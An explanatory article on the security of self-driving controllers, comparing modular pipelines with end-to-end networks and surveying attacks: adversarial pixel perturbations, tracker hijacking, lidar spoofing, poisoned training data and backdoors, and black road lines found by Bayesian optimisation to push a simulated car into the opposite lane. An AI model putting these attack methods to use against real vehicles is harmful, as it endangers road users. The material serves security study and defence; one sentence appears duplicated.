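# Security of cyber-physical systems with end-to-end learned controllers

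## Modular pipelines and end-to-end learned controllers

In a cyber-physical system, such as a self-driving car, drone or warehouse robot, software reads sensors and acts on the physical world through actuators in a continuous loop. For a long time, engineers mostly built this software as a chain of separate programs, each with a job that a person could describe, such as finding objects, predicting where they will go, choosing a path or working the pedals. Researchers have increasingly replaced the chain with one neural network trained on the whole task, from sensor readings to commands. The security of these systems concerns what an attacker can make the machine do by interfering with its sensors, its training or the commands sent to its motors, and this depends a good deal on which kind of software it uses.

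### The control loop

In a self-driving car, sensors measure the surroundings, a controller turns the measurements into commands, and actuators such as the brakes and steering motor carry out the commands. Control engineers call the physical thing under control the plant, which here is the car on its road. The plant's motion changes what the sensors measure next, and the loop repeats. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) writes the driving case as y_t ← A(x_t). The input x_t contains the camera images at time t and readings from lidar (laser ranging), radar, satellite positioning, motion sensors and the speedometer. The output y_t contains values for steering, throttle and brake. In the paper's simulations, the controller A updates these three values 20 times a second.

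A modular pipeline is a controller built from separate stages that pass defined outputs to one another. When the vehicle ahead slows down, for example, the perception stage outputs a three-dimensional box around that vehicle, with a position and a speed. The prediction stage outputs the path the vehicle will probably follow over the next few seconds. The planning stage uses this prediction to produce a path and a target speed for the car itself, and the control stage outputs a brake command. Engineers chose the format of each stage's output and can read the data passed between stages.

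*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based driver, built for the CARLA driving simulator, that illustrates the middle of this chain. The driver skips perception because the simulator supplies the true position of every vehicle. It predicts the movement of every vehicle's bounding box in 50-millisecond steps, for one second on ordinary roads and four seconds at intersections, assuming that its own car does not brake. If its own box overlaps another at any future step, the driver sets the target speed to zero.

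A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller turns that target speed into a brake command. It takes the error e between the target and the measurement and computes the command as k_p·e + k_i·∫e dt + k_d·de/dt, so it responds to the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. An engineer sets the constant gains k_p, k_i and k_d, and no part of the formula is learned through training.

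An end-to-end controller takes in images of the same scene and outputs a brake value or a short planned path that slows the car. Its intermediate values are long lists of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. If the car brakes late, there may be no bounding box for an engineer to check.

### Four designs under one name

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, rightly complain that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. They apply it to any system whose training optimises the mapping from driving inputs to a final action or plan, whatever its internal structure. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, used an even looser definition, requiring only that a neural network make the main driving decisions. At least four designs fit these definitions.

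The narrowest end-to-end design is a single network that maps pixels to commands. Tampuu and colleagues trace it to ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's shallow network, which computed a steering angle from camera and radar images and kept a test car in its lane on public roads. NVIDIA later revived the idea with a much larger network that steered a commercial vehicle on highways and residential streets. The output of such a network goes directly to the actuator. The network produces a command for the present instant but no plan, which is a weakness when braking. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that this can delay the reaction to a sudden obstacle and make successive commands jerky.

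Systems with jointly trained modules keep the named stages but train them together inside one network. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard example, UniAD. One module detects and tracks other road users, and another maps lanes and crossings. A third outputs several possible future paths for each road user, and a fourth outputs a grid showing which areas of the ground will be occupied. A planner then produces waypoints, a short series of future positions for the car. The modules mostly pass each other sets of learned vectors, called queries, where an older pipeline would pass boxes. The plan does not depend only on the readable outputs. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which the tracking module missed objects but the planned path remained reasonable.

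UniAD also includes a step that is not learned. When the system runs, an optimiser shifts the planned path away from grid cells that the network marks as occupied, while a second term in its cost function keeps the path close to the original. On the recorded nuScenes driving data, this step cut the collision rate at a three-second horizon from 1.39% to 1.05%, but moved the path slightly further from the one the human driver took.

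The label "end-to-end" fits less well for the third design, in which a network predicts waypoints for a classical controller. Chitta and colleagues' TransFuser takes camera images and lidar and outputs four waypoints, which two PID controllers convert into steering, throttle and brake. Wu and colleagues, who use the same arrangement in one branch of their system, TCP, explain that the spacing between successive waypoints gives the desired speed and their direction gives the steering. When the vehicle ahead slows, the network should place its waypoints closer together, and the PID controller brakes because the car is now faster than the spacing implies.

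TransFuser also has hand-written rules. If the car has stood still for 55 seconds, one rule makes it creep forward at 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds. A safety check cancels the creeping if the lidar detects anything in a small rectangle in front of the car. That check reads the lidar directly, so in this one situation a sensor signal can reach the brake without passing through the network.

Chitta and colleagues call all this end-to-end driving. The term is defensible for the training, since a single process fits everything from the sensor readings to the waypoints. But it is misleading about what reaches the brakes, because the learned network's output passes through hand-written rules or a classical controller before it reaches the actuators. "Hybrid design" is the better term for that arrangement, though a system can be both hybrid and trained end to end.

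The controller behind the network affects how well the vehicle drives. *Tuning the feedback controller gains is a simple way to improve autonomous driving performance* (2024) reports better driving from TCP after its speed controller's proportional gain was raised from 5 to 11 and its integral gain was cut from 0.5 to 0.1. Hybrids are also typical in research. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, list the nine open-source systems submitted to CARLA's public leaderboard between 2019 and 2023. Five have networks that output only waypoints, three output only commands, and TCP outputs both. Some add rules that compare the network's output with the satellite-positioning route and can override that output. Wong and colleagues found that these rules can also weaken an attack.

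The newest of the four designs is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot or vehicle actions. It converts both inputs into numerical units called tokens and processes them together, typically in a Transformer, a type of network that weighs every token against the others. The output may be waypoints, action tokens or, in the driving model EMMA, a plan written as text. A VLA can describe the slowing vehicle in a sentence while it plans a path in which the car brakes. Guan and colleagues warn that the explanation and the action may not match, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the car braked.

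### How the networks learn, and why developers want them

Most of these driving networks learn by imitation, training on recordings of a human or automatic expert until their outputs match what the expert did in the same situation. TransFuser trained on 228,000 recorded frames of the rule-based driver described above, and its main measure of error is the sum of the distances between predicted and expert waypoints, Σ‖w_t − w_t*‖₁. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. Guan and colleagues judge this method less common in driving, though developers combine the two. TCP, for example, imitates an expert that was trained by reinforcement learning.

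A well-known flaw of imitation is that the network trains on situations the expert got into but has to deal with those its own driving produces. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of an expert who always kept to the middle of the lane, so the network never learned to return from the edge. TransFuser's creeping rule addresses a related problem. A stationary car in the recordings mostly stays stationary, so a network that imitates them may stop and never set off again.

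Developers accept these troubles because a modular pipeline loses information between its stages. A bounding box keeps only a vehicle's type, position, size and motion, and no later stage can recover the rest. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a car hidden from view at night whose headlights reflect off other objects, revealing its presence. A planner that receives only a list of boxes has no access to such a reflection, which a network trained on the whole image can use.

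A network trained on the whole image can use such a reflection, while a planner that receives only a list of boxes cannot.

The other attraction is joint optimisation. A separately trained perception stage aims to detect all objects equally well, although a nearby moving car matters far more to driving than a distant parked one. Training all the stages against the final plan weights errors by their effect on that plan. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) still names joint optimisation of perception, decision-making and control as a main reason for the approach. On nuScenes, Hu and colleagues' complete UniAD, which trains the intermediate tasks jointly with the planner, had an average collision rate of 0.430%. The rate was 0.773% for their planner trained without those tasks and 0.941% for a version that trained them as separate branches on shared features. The comparison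 supports keeping the intermediate stages and training them together in the right order.

It is harder to establish how far these designs have reached production. Tesla reported 1.48 million active subscriptions to its FSD (Full Self-Driving) software for the second quarter of 2026, up 56% in a year. *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) had reported 1.28 million. The company's first-quarter highlights, which MyToken reposted, list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage and an improved neural network for vision in FSD version 14.3. Many customers' cars therefore contain learned components, but this information doesn't show which of the four designs FSD follows or what rules apply to its networks' outputs before they reach the brakes. Research systems are a poor guide to production designs, since Wong and colleagues knew of no deployed product that uses any of the driving systems they attacked.

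### Tests and attackers

In the driving literature, an open-loop test feeds a controller recorded sensor readings and compares its output with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the controller's commands change what it senses next. Suppose the controller brakes half a second late. In the open-loop test, the next frame still shows the gap that the human driver kept, so the mistake counts as a small position error. In the closed-loop test, the gap shrinks, the next frame shows the car ahead closer, and the controller has to respond to a situation it created. Sahu and colleagues stress that errors under attack can cascade in this way.

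Tests on recordings can also mislead because, as Guan and colleagues note, a network may score well by relying on the car's own speed and route while making little use of the images. An attack on the camera could then look harmless only because the network barely uses what the camera sees. UniAD's results above come from recordings, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) remarked that nobody had yet demonstrated the system in a closed loop.

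Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators, whose images and traffic differ from those on real roads. In the CARLA simulator, the usual measure is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route with one of each scores 42. Even with no attacker present, TransFuser's driving was far from safe, averaging 47.3 on the long, crowded routes that Chitta and colleagues designed, compared with 76.9 for the rule-based expert.

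Attacks often rely on adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input chosen to make a trained model give a wrong output. The change may be faint digital noise across an image or an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern placed in the camera's view. The difficulty of finding such a change depends on the attacker's access to the system. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which change to the input moves the output furthest. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system. A black-box attacker can only observe the system's behaviour, and must either try many inputs or develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target.

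Authors apply the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box inconsistently. Wong and colleagues call their attacker white-box because he has the image network's parameters, even though he knows nothing about the PID controller or the rules behind it. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, present a grey-box attack that supposedly requires the attacker to know only that the target contains a Transformer. Their formal threat model, however, also gives the attacker gradients from that Transformer, which show how its internal values respond to each pixel. Sahu and colleagues use a stricter definition and do not let their black-box attacker even query the system.

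## What changes for an attacker when the modules are removed

The attack surface of a system is the set of points at which an attacker can influence what the system does. For a car whose controller turns sensor readings x_t into commands y_t, this means any point where a change can alter y_t or what the actuators do with it. The surface therefore includes the road scene, the sensors, the controller's code and trained weights, the training data, and the wiring to the brakes. The definition does not account for how hard each point is to reach or how much an attacker gains there, so counting entry points is a poor way to compare two designs.

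### Entry points removed, kept and added

Replacing a modular pipeline with one network removes the messages between stages, which malware inside the car could otherwise edit directly. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes malware by Jha and colleagues that altered the outputs of detection, tracking and sensor fusion, making a car in the next lane seem to move across or removing the car in front from the data. An attacker with the same access to an end-to-end controller could still overwrite its internal values, but would first have to work out which of them affect the brakes.

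Removing the modules also removes hand-written planning rules and their weaknesses. For example, Wan and colleagues describe how objects at selected places near a road can make a planner brake or take a detour unnecessarily. Their paper is one of 121 on sensor attacks and defences that Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed in their survey, *SoK*.

Removing the modules leaves most of the attack surface in place. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists the traditional threats as false signals to sensors and actuators, network attacks and insider misuse. None of these depends on how the controller is divided up. Training data was also part of the attack surface to some extent already, because modular pipelines contained learned object detectors.

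When the modules are removed, training data begins to affect the driving decisions themselves. An attacker could influence braking by tampering with the recordings from which a network learns when to brake, or with the rewards used in reinforcement learning. In a vision-language-action model, the written instruction is another entry point.

How much changes depends on the design. A network that maps pixels directly to commands removes the most modules. A design with jointly trained modules keeps a tracker and a predictor in learned form, and a hybrid keeps its classical controller and any rules around it.

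### The argument for greater exposure

Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that end-to-end learning exposes a "cross-module attack surface", because one change to the input corrupts perception and planning together. They add that an error may enter during perception and only become visible in the command, which makes its source hard to trace. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also call end-to-end models highly vulnerable, on the ground that they act directly on raw sensor input. Both are surveys, and neither supports the claim with a measured comparison of the two designs. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

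1. Engineers can inspect and check the outputs that modules pass to one another.
2. An end-to-end design removes or hides those outputs.
3. The network is differentiable from sensor to command, so an attacker who knows its parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the command. Trackers and rule-based planners interrupt that calculation.
4. The control logic lies in the training data and the weights, so tampering with either changes control.

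If all four hold, an attacker needs less effort to change the car's motion, and the defender has fewer places to notice.

Engineers can inspect a modular pipeline. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in another survey titled *SoK*, wrote that industry prefers modular designs because they are easy to debug and interpret, and because fixed safety rules are easy to add. They also wrote that end-to-end designs existed only for demonstration, which is now out of date. But inspection only helps if somebody has written a check and the attacker's error is crude enough to fail it. For example, a check on plausible motion will reject a bounding box that jumps ten metres between frames, but will probably accept one that has moved slightly to the left.

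The claim about hidden outputs is fully true only of a network that maps pixels to commands. In other designs, a monitor can still check some outputs, such as UniAD's tracks or a hybrid's waypoints. But Hu and colleagues show an example where the planned path is sensible even though the system missed objects. The reverse could also happen, so a monitor could see tracks that look right while the plan is wrong. I would therefore weaken the claim to say that readable outputs, where they exist, no longer determine the command.

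### Gradients, trackers and the braking car

The premise about gradients needs a little mathematics. Let y be the brake command and x_i the value of pixel i. For a small change δ to the image,

y(x + δ) ≈ y(x) + Σ_i (∂y/∂x_i)·δ_i.

If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the largest shift this approximation allows is ε·Σ_i |∂y/∂x_i|. The attacker reaches it by raising or lowering each pixel by ε, according to the sign of its derivative. Each pixel contributes very little, but the contributions add up because a camera image can contain hundreds of thousands of pixels.

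For a pipeline, the same calculation has to pass through every stage:

∂brake/∂pixel = (∂brake/∂plan)·(∂plan/∂track)·(∂track/∂box)·(∂box/∂pixel).

To find which pixels to change, an attacker can compute the gradient of a modular controller's output with respect to its input pixels. This gradient is a product of the modules' derivatives, so a single derivative that is zero or undefined makes it useless. Under the overlap rule of TransFuser's expert driver, for example, a tiny shift in a bounding box usually leaves the target speed unchanged, so the derivative is zero. At the point where the boxes begin to overlap, the speed jumps and the derivative is undefined.

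Trackers contain similar jumps. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied the usual design, which links the boxes from successive camera frames into one track per object. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, stores each object's position and velocity and predicts where the object will be in the next frame. A matching step then assigns each new box to the track whose prediction it overlaps best, and the filter uses that box to correct the track.

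The tracker creates a track only after it has detected an object in H frames, which filters out brief false alarms, and deletes a track only after R frames without a match. Jia and colleagues used recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

To hide the slowing car ahead by attacking the detector, an attacker must make the detector miss the car in 60 consecutive frames before the tracker drops it. Jia and colleagues express this as a required success rate above 98%, since 59 misses in 60 frames are still not enough. The best road test they cite, by Zhao and colleagues, reached 72% with a car moving at 30 km/h. If frames were independent, an attack with that rate would cause 60 consecutive misses about three times in a billion. Successive frames look alike, so the attacker's real odds would be higher, but the tracker clearly provides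 substantial protection against missed detections.

However, the tracker offers less protection when the car ahead is braking. A filter that stores only position and velocity assumes that a car it can no longer detect keeps moving at its last known speed. If the detections stop just as the car ahead begins to brake at 5 m/s², its track will be 2.5 metres too far ahead after one second and 10 metres after two. The planner still receives a track for the car, but the track doesn't show it slowing down. This follows from the filter's model of motion; Jia and colleagues did not test this case.

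Tracker hijacking is a much quicker attack. A patch on the target makes the detector stop reporting the true box and report a false one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough to the predicted position for the tracker to match it to the existing track, which gives the track a false sideways velocity. When the attack stops and the true box returns, it may no longer match the displaced track. The false track can then survive for two seconds, while the real car has no track for the six frames needed to start a new one.

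On average, hijacking required two to three successfully attacked frames. With three, Jia and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100%, compared with at most about 25% for attacks that only suppressed detections. One frame was enough in 30% of cases under one of the filter's noise settings and in 50% under another. The attacker in these tests could calculate gradients through the detector and knew how the tracker worked.

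The attacks were digital changes to 20 recorded clips, which the researchers selected from a random sample of 100. An attack succeeded if the target's box no longer matched any existing track. The tests did not involve a planner or brakes. A false car that crosses the lane for two seconds could well cause an emergency stop. I find the collision scenario less convincing, because the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds, and a car at 30 km/h travels less than two metres in that time.

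The method is also relevant to the premise about gradients, because Jia and colleagues never calculated a gradient through the tracker. They searched separately for the best position for the false box and used gradients only to make the detector produce the box there. Because of the tracker's jumps, the attacker needed an extra step and some knowledge of the system, but the jumps did not block the attack.

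Tests that include more of the car still support the idea of a buffer. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three earlier object-hiding attacks, with four detectors, in a model that also contained tracking, planning and control. It identified limitations that kept these attacks from reliably affecting the car's behaviour, then proposed a new attack designed for the whole system. Shen and colleagues tested attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that results for the detector alone often contradicted those for the whole car.

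An attacker facing an end-to-end network only has to lower the brake output, not make the car ahead disappear. The network may still encode the car correctly in its internal values, and no counter requires the attack to succeed 60 times before the command changes.

This gives the attacker a real but limited advantage. A network without memory processes each image independently, so its output is correct again as soon as the disturbance ends. At 20 updates per second, losing 6 m/s² of braking for one update leaves the car only 0.3 m/s faster than it would otherwise be. To suppress braking for half a second, the attacker has to succeed on ten consecutive updates. A hijacked tracker, by contrast, can stay wrong for two seconds after two or three bad frames. The memory that protects a pipeline against brief errors also prolongs any that get through, and an end-to-end network that carries information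 between frames may have the same weakness.

The gradient describes only one pass through the network. The next image depends on how the real car moved, and the network's parameters do not contain that information. The attacker also needs those parameters or a good substitute. Of the 21 attacks that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues examined, only four treated the model as a black box. Demontis and colleagues found that researchers had not tried most attacks on actual cars and had largely left open whether an attacker could compute the changes fast enough. So the premise is correct for a white-box attacker facing a fully differentiable network. It shows that the attack is easier to calculate, but not that it is easier to carry out on a road.

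### Control logic in data and weights

I think the last premise is the strongest. Tampering with the training data of a pipeline's detector can make it miss cars, but it cannot change a separate rule that tells the planner to brake for a detected car. In a network that maps pixels to commands, any such rule exists only in the weights. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that Piazzesi and colleagues altered the weights and input images of a trained driving agent in the CARLA simulator. The agent then steered wrongly and ignored traffic lights, and some runs ended in collisions.

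An attacker who can rewrite weights inside a car can probably rewrite planner code as well. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, can expose either alteration because it changes when the file does. Removing the modules makes the most difference to attacks made before training ends. Reviewers can read planner code to look for suspicious rules, but they cannot read millions of weights to find behavior learned from poisoned recordings. Such behavior includes backdoors, which stay dormant until a chosen trigger appears. The attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the data before training, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider hard in practice.

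### The case against modular pipelines

Supporters of end-to-end designs can reply that a pipeline gives an attacker more to exploit. Each stage has its own algorithm to deceive, and each message between stages rests on assumptions that an attacker can break. Later stages then use the false message as if it were correct. For example, a planner that receives only a bounding box for a nonexistent car has no image to check for features such as wheels.

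Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed support for this view with their System Error Propagation Graph, which maps how a false sensor reading becomes a physical event. Each node is a physical attack, an error in a component or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each connection has a condition that must hold before the error can pass. The graph is a directed hypergraph, so one connection can join several nodes. This is useful for sensor fusion, where a camera error and a lidar error may have to occur together.

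Each node also has six attributes. Precision is how accurately the attacker controls the error, continuity is how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame, and intensity is how far it exceeds ordinary faults. The other three are whether the victim vehicle is moving, whether the error changes over time, and how close to the vehicle the error takes effect.

Rules determine how these attributes change along the way. For example, if an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity cannot exceed "medium". Tracking can raise medium continuity to "high" because a tracker fills gaps. To cause braking or a collision, the effect must be close to a moving vehicle. Two experts built each graph separately and then settled their differences.

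The worked example is a lidar attack that fakes a car ahead to cause needless braking. On the direct path, false laser returns make the detector report a ghost car, and the planner brakes for it. This works only if the ghost car is close, and faking an object within five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

In the second attack path, the attacker fakes a moving car further away, at medium range, and sustains it over many frames. The tracker turns the intermittent detections into a steady track, and the prediction stage extends the track until it crosses the victim's path. The planner then brakes hard for a conflict that exists only in the prediction. The attack still has to dominate the fusion of lidar and camera data. But the tracker and predictor make up for the attacker's inability to place a convincing object nearby, so in this example the modules clearly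 help the attacker.

The survey draws eight findings from its graphs, and six of them concern obstacles to attacks or flaws in how researchers test them:

- Combining several types of sensor hinders attacks on one of them, yet researchers tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation with such fusion in place.
- Weather, lighting and limited knowledge of the target reduce an attacker's precision.
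- Some attacks only work if the error lasts over many frames.
- An error usually has to appear close to the vehicle to cause hard braking or a collision, and close objects are harder to fake.
- Simplified test systems can mislead. The open-source driving system Apollo, for instance, may switch off prediction for slow objects, which would defeat a published attack that relies on predicting the motion of a parked car.
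- Indirect errors, such as a misread sign or a processing delay, cause harm only in carefully designed scenarios.
- Tracking and prediction can amplify detection errors, provided the attacker achieves high precision and continuity.
- Errors in the car's estimate of its own position spread to detection, prediction and planning.

The graphs also suggested 12 attack vectors that earlier work had overlooked. The last column of the table names the part of the system each one mainly works through.

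| Overlooked vector | What the attacker does | Part exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification against tracking | Makes an object's apparent type change, so its track breaks | Tracker |
| Delay between sensors | Slows camera or lidar processing, so the combined data come from different moments | Sensor fusion |
| Position error against prediction | Disturbs the car's own position estimate, which distorts other cars' apparent paths | Predictor |
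| Lidar spoofing against tracking | Uses false laser returns to mislead the tracker | Tracker |
| Lidar spoofing for misclassification | Makes the lidar detector report the wrong type of object | Detector |
| Physical object for misclassification | Places an object that both camera and lidar data misrepresent | Detector |
| Joint attack along the pipeline | Shapes one error to pass through detection, tracking and prediction | Tracker and predictor |
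| Sound or electromagnetic interference against tracking | Blurs the camera image until tracks disappear or swap | Tracker |
| Joint camera and lidar attack | Coordinates two false readings to defeat fusion | Sensor fusion |
| Joint satellite and motion-sensor attack | Does the same for the car's position estimate | Sensor fusion |
| Joint perception and planning attack | Fakes objects where the planner is known to overreact | Planner |
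| Long-term combined attack | Chains different attacks to suit a scenario, such as holding a car at an intersection | Varies |

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the first three on nuScenes recordings, using published networks for detection, tracking and prediction. Changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard that car's history, and the new track was too short for a prediction. Delaying the lidar data by one second made the fused detector miss a vehicle ten metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the recording car's estimated position led to a prediction that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. The researchers inserted the errors into the data themselves, and no car responded to them, so the tests show that the errors spread but not that an attacker could cause a crash.

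Half of the vectors depend on a separate tracker, predictor or planner, which a network that maps pixels to commands does not have. The opposing case is right about this, but it does not show that the network is safer. Zhang and colleagues excluded end-to-end driving from their survey, so they have no equivalent list for it, and a learned network may contain its own amplifiers that nobody has mapped. They also describe obstacles to attacking a pipeline. It gives an attacker many routes, but several of them require an error that is precise, lasting and close at the same time.

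### Failures that neither security tradition covers

Both sides of this argument assume that the danger lies in a part of the controller or in the links between parts. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is enough for embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot or a car. Research on language models focuses on harmful instructions and outputs, while classical security for cyber-physical systems focuses on sensors, actuators, timing and stable control. Ma, Guo and colleagues argue that many failures come from a mismatch between the two, and they give four reasons.

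Their first reason is that a plan can make sense in words and still be physically dangerous, since words like "move quickly" leave out force, friction and contact. The second is that the same action can be safe in one physical state and harmful in another. They also argue that small errors grow as they pass around the loop of perception, decision and action, partly because modules seldom pass on estimates of their uncertainty. Finally, steps that are each safe can form an unsafe sequence.

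I think the survey overstates how new some of this is. Control engineers have long known that stopping distance depends on speed and grip, and Zhang and colleagues traced how errors grow through ordinary pipelines that have no language model. The survey's point that a sensible plan can still lead to an unsafe movement is more distinctive, especially for vision-language-action models, where text can influence a motor directly.

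The four reasons also weaken the case for modules. If safe steps can combine into an unsafe sequence, checking each message between stages will not guarantee safe driving. In the braking scene, every box and track may pass its check while the car approaches slightly too fast for a wet road. With either type of controller, a useful check on the brake command would need the car's speed, the distance ahead and the grip of the tyres.

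## Attacks through the camera image

An attacker who works through the camera alters the images so that the controller issues wrong commands. One wrong command seldom moves a car far, and the next image reflects the car's response to it, so the attacker has to plan the alterations over a whole drive.

### From one image to a whole drive

Early adversarial perturbations mostly targeted classifiers, networks that assign a label to an image. Given an image x and a classifier m, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

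m(x + δ) ≠ m(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε limits how far any pixel may change. The attack succeeds if the label changes and fails if it doesn't. A driving network outputs numbers, so the attacker maximises |m(x + δ) − m(x)| instead, and somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as success. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, show an example of each. Pixel changes of at most 15, on a scale from 0 to 255, turned a classifier's label for a photograph of a Labrador into "Saluki", another breed of dog. Changes of at most 2 moved a driving network's steering output from 0.1° to 21°.

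Even the 21° error does not tell us where the car would end up. For that, the attacker's objective has to include the control loop. Let s_t be the car's position, heading and speed at time t. The camera produces an image x_t from s_t and the altered scene, the controller outputs y_t = A(x_t), and the car moves to a new state s_{t+1} = f(s_t, y_t). Over a drive of T updates, the attacker's problem is

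max over δ in S of Σ_t d(y_t(δ), y_t(0)).

Here y_t(0) is the command at the same moment of an undisturbed drive, and d measures the difference between two commands. Replacing commands with positions gives an objective based on path deviation. The set S contains the changes the attacker can make. For digital noise, these are all patterns that change no pixel by more than ε. For a physical attack, they are the patterns that somebody could print or paint. A physical pattern stays the same throughout the drive, but its appearance in the image grows and changes shape as the car approaches.

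Each camera image depends on all the controller's earlier commands. A pattern that steers the car left in one frame changes the next frame, and may even end up out of view. To compute the gradient for optimising the pattern, an attacker would therefore have to differentiate through the car's physics and the camera's optics as well as the network. The attacker can avoid this calculation by simulating the drive many times and keeping the patterns that work. Optimising on recorded images takes less computation, but the effect may not survive once the car responds.

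### How long an error has to last

A simple model of a car shows why the objective adds up errors over many frames. At speed v, with wheelbase L and the front wheels off by a small angle φ, the heading changes at a rate of vφ/L. After t seconds the car has moved sideways by about

v²φt² / (2L).

At 16 m/s (58 km/h), an uncorrected steering-angle error of 0.01 radians (just over half a degree) moves a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase 0.46 metres sideways in one second and 1.8 metres in two. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the lane line after about 1.4 seconds.

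If the error lasts for only one update in a controller that runs 20 times a second, the heading changes by less than 0.2°. Without correction, the car would drift about five centimetres over the next second, but a working controller would correct the error. A steering error ten times as large would in theory cause ten times the drift, but a steering motor could hardly turn the wheels that far in a twentieth of a second.

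Even a lasting steering error may not take the car off the road. Suppose an attack adds a constant 0.01 radians to the steering output, while the controller still steers back by 0.02 radians for every metre the car is off centre. The two effects cancel half a metre off centre, so the car settles there, still inside its lane. To push it further, the attacker needs a larger error or one that also weakens the controller's recovery. An open-loop test cannot show where the car will settle, because the steering output does not move the car in such a test.

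Braking has a similar requirement. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, tested two well-known attacks that hide stop signs from a detector. In a closed-loop test at speeds common on roads with stop signs, neither changed the car's behaviour. This can happen because a car at 16 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 25.6 metres to stop, so hiding the sign only when the car is closer than that is too late. If the attack fails for several frames at longer range, a tracker can register the sign and retain it.

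The same group's fuller study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, counted a stop-sign attack as successful only if the car passed the stop line. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the study found that earlier attacks were designed without considering the car's physical properties, such as its braking limits, steering rate and camera position. An attack designed around these properties increased the rate of traffic violations by around 70%. Attacks on stop signs can therefore work, but the earlier ones were optimised to cause detection errors regardless of when those errors would matter. The tests used a modular pipeline, in which a tracker can compensate for a few bad frames. An end-to-end network may have no tracker, but the car still needs the same distance to stop.

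### Black lines on a simulated road

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues demonstrated an early attack optimised over whole drives. They wanted a simple change to the road that would cause a lane violation or a crash without looking suspicious, so they chose black lines, which resemble skid marks. They placed these lines on roads in an early version of the CARLA simulator.

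The main target was an imitation-learning network that came with CARLA. It received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right", and it output steering, throttle and brake values directly. The search for effective lines used the results of simulated drives instead of gradients, so the attacker did not need the network's parameters, but did need a copy of the network that could be run hundreds of times on a model of the same road.

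Boloor and colleagues tried three graded objectives for the search, because an objective that counts only crashes scores a near miss the same as a perfect drive. In the formulas below, θ_t is the steering output and p_t the car's position in frame t, and a superscript 0 marks values from the drive without an attack.

- The steering sum is Σ θ_t. The attacker maximises it to send the car right, or minimises it to send the car left.
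- The steering difference is Σ |θ_t − θ_t⁰|, which counts every departure from normal steering in either direction.
- The path deviation is √(Σ ‖p_t − p_t⁰‖²), which measures how far the car strays from its normal path.

Each simulated drive took 20 to 40 seconds. At the resolution the researchers wanted, an exhaustive search over two parallel lines needed 1,440 drives, and allowing the lines to point in different directions raised this to 12,960. They turned to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. For an untested pattern δ, the model gives an expected score μ(δ) and an uncertainty σ(δ). If y_max is the best score so far, the expected improvement is

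u(δ) = (μ − y_max)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − y_max)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The first term is larger for patterns predicted to score well, and the second is larger for patterns whose predicted scores are uncertain. The program simulates the pattern with the highest u, adds the result to its data and repeats. After 400 random trials and 600 chosen this way, Bayesian optimisation had found more successful patterns than a random search or a coarse grid search with the same number of drives.

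The table gives the outcomes of 600 drives for each objective and type of road.

| Objective | Left turn: entered opposite lane | Straight road: entered opposite lane | Right turn: entered opposite lane | Right turn: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 81.8% | 1% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Path deviation | 35.4% | 76.2% | 40.2% | 24.0% |
| Steering difference | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% | 95.2% |

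These percentages come from a search that keeps returning to patterns that worked, so they show how well each objective guides the search. They are weak evidence of how likely a stray black line is to make a car crash.

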